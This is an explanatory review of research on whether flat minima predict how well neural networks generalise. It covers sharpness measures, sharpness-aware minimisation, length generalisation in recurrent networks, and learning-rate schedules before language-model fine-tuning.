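An experiment that varies only the batch size cannot separate the effect of sharpness from other effects of batch size. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings, each with three values, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because even small differences in training loss help to predict how well a network generalises.

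They then tested how well more than 40 measures, including several kinds of sharpness, ranked the networks by the gap between training and test error. Each measure's score is a rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The best sharpness measure is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. It scored 0.48, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. Many measures that use the size of the weights did much worse, and one well-known bound scored −0.54.

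The next table gives scores only for networks that differ in a single setting. The last column ranks them by that setting rather than by sharpness, using an order fixed in advance, such as "a higher learning rate is better".

| Setting that varies | Score of sharpness | Score of the setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
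| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |

When networks differed only in learning rate, sharpness predicted their ranking by generalisation barely better than the learning rate itself did. When they differed only in dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the dropout setting predicted the ranking almost perfectly, while sharpness hardly predicted it at all.

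Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They measured how much sharpness helps predict which of two networks generalises better when any two of the seven settings are already known. Sharpness scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. High scores were hard to reach because many of the networks performed so similarly. An imaginary oracle that knew each network's true generalisation gap to within about 5 percentage points scored 0.050. No two settings could fully account for the predictive value of sharpness, although the other five were still free to vary.

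Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that averages over many settings can hide the ones in which a measure fails.

### Transformers and unfamiliar data

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the same link in larger models. They used adaptive sharpness, which allows for rescaling of the weights, and compared only networks trained on the same data with the same architecture. Three of their collections came from other researchers:

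| Networks | What differed between them | Link between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | None, or flatter networks did worse |
| 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training time, augmentation and others | None on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on sketches and other unusual images |
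| 50 versions of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |

The learning rate probably explains the reversal for CLIP. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning led to flatter solutions, but they also changed more of what the model had learned in pre-training, which helped it with unusual images.

Every run in the BERT collection used the same learning rate. The error on one set of trick questions ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness predicted almost none of this variation. But runs with identical settings may differ little in sharpness, which would make a link between sharpness and error harder to detect.

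Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks clearly did better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

Sharpness and test error can be positively correlated within every group of networks but uncorrelated or negatively correlated when the groups are pooled. In a hypothetical example, two networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 8% and 9%, and two trained with it have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 4% and 5%. The flatter network in each pair has the lower error, but the Kendall rank correlation over all four is −0.33 because augmentation raised sharpness and lowered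 error.

In both CIFAR-10 collections, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, so the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation could depend on whether higher learning rates help. They often help a ResNet trained from random weights, which makes flatter networks look better, but they hurt CLIP on unusual images, which makes flatter networks look worse.

### A new measure in 2025

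Zhang and colleagues report that their Rényi sharpness, which scores how uneven the Hessian's eigenvalues are, correlates more strongly and consistently with generalisation than any other measure they tested, including adaptive sharpness. They tested ResNets and small vision transformers on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

The measure has an adjustable number α. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue divided by the trace, Rényi sharpness is

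−(1/(1 − α)) · log Σ pᵢ^α

Values of α below 1 give more weight to small eigenvalues, and values above 1 give more weight to large ones. The choice of α can therefore change which of two solutions ranks as sharper. If one solution has eigenvalues of 80, 10, 5 and 5 and another has 50, 50, 0 and 0, their scores at α = 0.5 are −1.01 and −0.69, so the second is sharper. At α = 1.5 the scores are −0.52 and −0.69, so the first is sharper.

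For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported the α with the highest correlation, and they computed the measure for single layers and for the whole network. Picking the best of several attempts inflates a correlation. This is less of a concern here because they also tuned the perturbation size of two rival measures, over 13 values, and because the best α matched, in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, a rule they derived from the shape of the spectrum.

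Their networks differed in learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, so the old confound remains. A harder test would fix α in advance and apply the measure to the CLIP and BERT collections, where adaptive sharpness failed.

### Lowering sharpness on purpose

Correlations cannot settle whether flatness helps, so some researchers change the optimiser to seek it. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for this purpose in a paper published in 2021. Each update computes two gradients. Here is one update in the two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)², starting from (2, 0.55) with a learning rate of 0.1:

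1. Compute the gradient at the current weights, which is (0.055, 0.2).
2. Move a fixed distance ρ uphill along it. With ρ = 0.1 this leads to (2.027, 0.646), where the loss is 0.048 instead of 0.005.
3. Compute the gradient there, which is (0.200, 0.628).
4. Go back to the original weights and take the step with this second gradient, which leads to (1.980, 0.487).

The SAM step lowers the imbalance a² − b² by 0.0146, whereas an ordinary gradient step would lower it by 0.0004, about a fortieth as much. SAM always takes its second gradient partway up the valley wall, so it pushes the weights towards the flattest minimum, (1, 1), as overshooting does at the edge of stability. This push cannot improve any prediction in this model.

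Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often improves test accuracy in real networks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with SGD over five runs per network. SAM raised test accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet the gain was 1.1 points, less than the uncertainty in the SGD result. They trained both methods for the same number of epochs, but SAM computes a second gradient in each update, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

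Low sharpness may not fully explain why algorithms that minimise it find networks that generalise well. In 2023, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that flatness guarantees good generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to generalise too. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so something besides low sharpness must explain their success.

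The comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, Eigen-SAM, a variant designed to lower the largest eigenvalue more effectively, scored 0.02 to 0.74 points below ordinary SAM on all three networks. Measurements of the sharpness each method reached would make this evidence more convincing.

By some measures, SAM does not end at flatter solutions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares networks trained with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. For each of ten random seeds, all versions of a network started with the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. Networks trained with one or more of these three techniques usually ended up sharper, by measures that allow for rescaling, than networks trained with none. They also tended to be more accurate on new images and more robust to corrupted ones,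 and their confidence tended to match their accuracy more closely.

Augmentation and weight decay usually stop a classifier from becoming extremely confident on its training images. Under cross-entropy, a less confident classifier has higher training loss and higher curvature, so the extra sharpness of networks trained with these methods may partly reflect lower confidence. The choice of measure also matters, since SAM led to larger basins in experiments by Fan and colleagues.

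### Tight boundaries without memorisation

The same researchers also tested the belief that a sharp solution is a sign of memorised data. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and moved the rings closer together in steps, using 100 random seeds at each distance. The network classified all new points correctly every time, but its sharpness, by two measures that account for rescaling, rose as the gap narrowed.

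When some of the points were given random labels for comparison, sharpness rose much further, by orders of magnitude on one measure, and test accuracy fell. Memorisation and a boundary that has to pass close to many points can therefore both produce sharp solutions, and sharpness alone cannot distinguish between them.

The experiment is limited evidence against the claim that flat minima generalise better, because each distance between the rings is a different task with its own loss landscape. The result is consistent with the flatter of two solutions to the *same* task generalising better. Training time may also contribute to the result, since all the networks with correct labels trained for 300 epochs and those with tighter boundaries may have been less confident at the end.

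### Flat minima that fail on longer sequences

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, compared solutions to the same task. They studied a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary h of what it has read. At each step it updates the summary and predicts the next item:

h ← W₁h + W₂y
prediction = W₃h

where y is the latest item. An item from i steps earlier affects the prediction through the product W₃W₁ⁱW₂. If all training sequences are short, the data determine this product only for small i.

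In the simplest case, each W is a single number and training covers one prediction per sequence. The training data then determine the product W₃W₂ but not W₁. After 50 steps, an item's influence shrinks to 0.5% of its original size if W₁ = 0.9 and grows 117-fold if W₁ = 1.1. Both networks fit the training data equally well, but the one with W₁ = 1.1 makes very inaccurate predictions on long sequences.

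Kamber and Parhi trained networks with a 128-number summary on 16,384 sequences from a known random process. The training sequences covered 4, 8 or 16 prediction steps, and the test sequences covered 10,000. The summary was large enough that networks at every global minimum made identical predictions within the training length. They used full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights at every learning rate, and stopped each run when its loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of the optimum.

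Runs with learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 never reached the edge of stability, and they predicted long sequences almost as well as the best possible method. Every run that reached the edge failed on sequences longer than those in training. Among these runs, higher learning rates led to flatter minima and worse failures. The largest relevant eigenvalue of W₁, which corresponds to the 0.9 or 1.1 above, also grew with the learning rate.

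This contradicts the general rule that flatter minima generalise better, since the solutions fit the same data equally well and the flatter ones did worse. It does not show that flatness causes the failure. Kamber and Parhi proved that multiplying W₂ by a constant and dividing W₃ by it can make any of these minima arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, however long the sequence. They suggest, but have not proved, that minima with a large eigenvalue in W₁ can be flatter than any minimum with a small one, so that a high learning rate makes the good solutions unstable.

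The effect may also be specific to such networks. Cem Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that higher learning rates helped transformers handle longer sequences.

### Learning rate decay and fine-tuning

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers to teach it to follow instructions. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which reduces the loss but lets the sharpness rise. Two studies from 2026 test whether the sharper model is a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

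Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They either held the learning rate constant after warmup or lowered it by one of several schedules. They then fine-tuned each model at a wide range of learning rates and kept the best result. Some models also had a middle stage of training on selected data. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule:

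| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, with middle stage | 0.062 higher | 0.8 points higher |
| 8 billion, with middle stage | 0.102 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with middle stage | 0.055 higher | 1.4 points higher |

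The constant learning rate did slightly better in all six comparisons, despite starting from a higher loss. In the smaller model, decay also led to a Hessian trace two to three times as high as the constant rate did. Across the schedules for that model, the trace and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.709.

Yano and colleagues conclude that flatter models adapt better. Their experiment shows that the learning-rate schedule affects how well a model adapts, because they set the schedule themselves. The evidence that sharpness is the reason is much weaker. With only seven schedules, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. The schedule also changes the loss, the size of the weights and how far they move, any of which could affect fine-tuning. In the river-valley picture, a constant learning rate leaves the model bouncing between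 the valley walls, which raises its loss. Fine-tuning at a low rate would stop the bouncing, so the model could make up the difference even if flatness had no effect.

Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pre-training can leave a model worse off after fine-tuning, which they called catastrophic overtraining. To study what a model forgets, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four open models, each with about 1 billion weights, at a range of learning rates. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had changed more.

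Measurements on one of the models during the first 100 steps suggest why. As a step gets longer, the change in the representations grows in proportion, but the loss falls by less and less. Suppose the slope along a step is 1 and the curvature is S. A step of length s then lowers the loss by s − ½Ss², so the distance travelled for each unit of improvement is

1/(1 − ½Ss)

With S = 1, this is 1.05 for steps of length 0.1 and 2 for steps of length 1. For steps of length 1, raising S to 1.5 doubles it to 4. So a higher learning rate and a sharper starting point each make the model travel further to learn the same amount.

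Rofin and colleagues argue that decay in pre-training raises sharpness, which increases forgetting. They found the same pattern in a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights. Runs that spent more time in sharp regions lost more of the coefficients needed only for the first task.

The two studies agree that decay can do harm, but they describe the role of sharpness differently. Yano and colleagues take a flat model to be more adaptable, while Rofin and colleagues describe a sharp model as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones. Both can be right, because Yano and colleagues' tests after fine-tuning cover general knowledge as well as instruction following, so a model that forgets less would score higher even if it learned no faster.

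A single correlation between learning rate, flatness and performance would also be misleading, because the two stages differ. A high rate at the end of pre-training seems to protect a model during later fine-tuning, while a high rate during fine-tuning makes it forget more, yet both lead to flatter solutions. To isolate the effect of sharpness, an experiment would have to change sharpness while keeping both learning rates fixed. Rofin and colleagues cite concurrent work by Watts and colleagues that comes closer to this, in which controlling sharpness during pre-training reduced forgetting.
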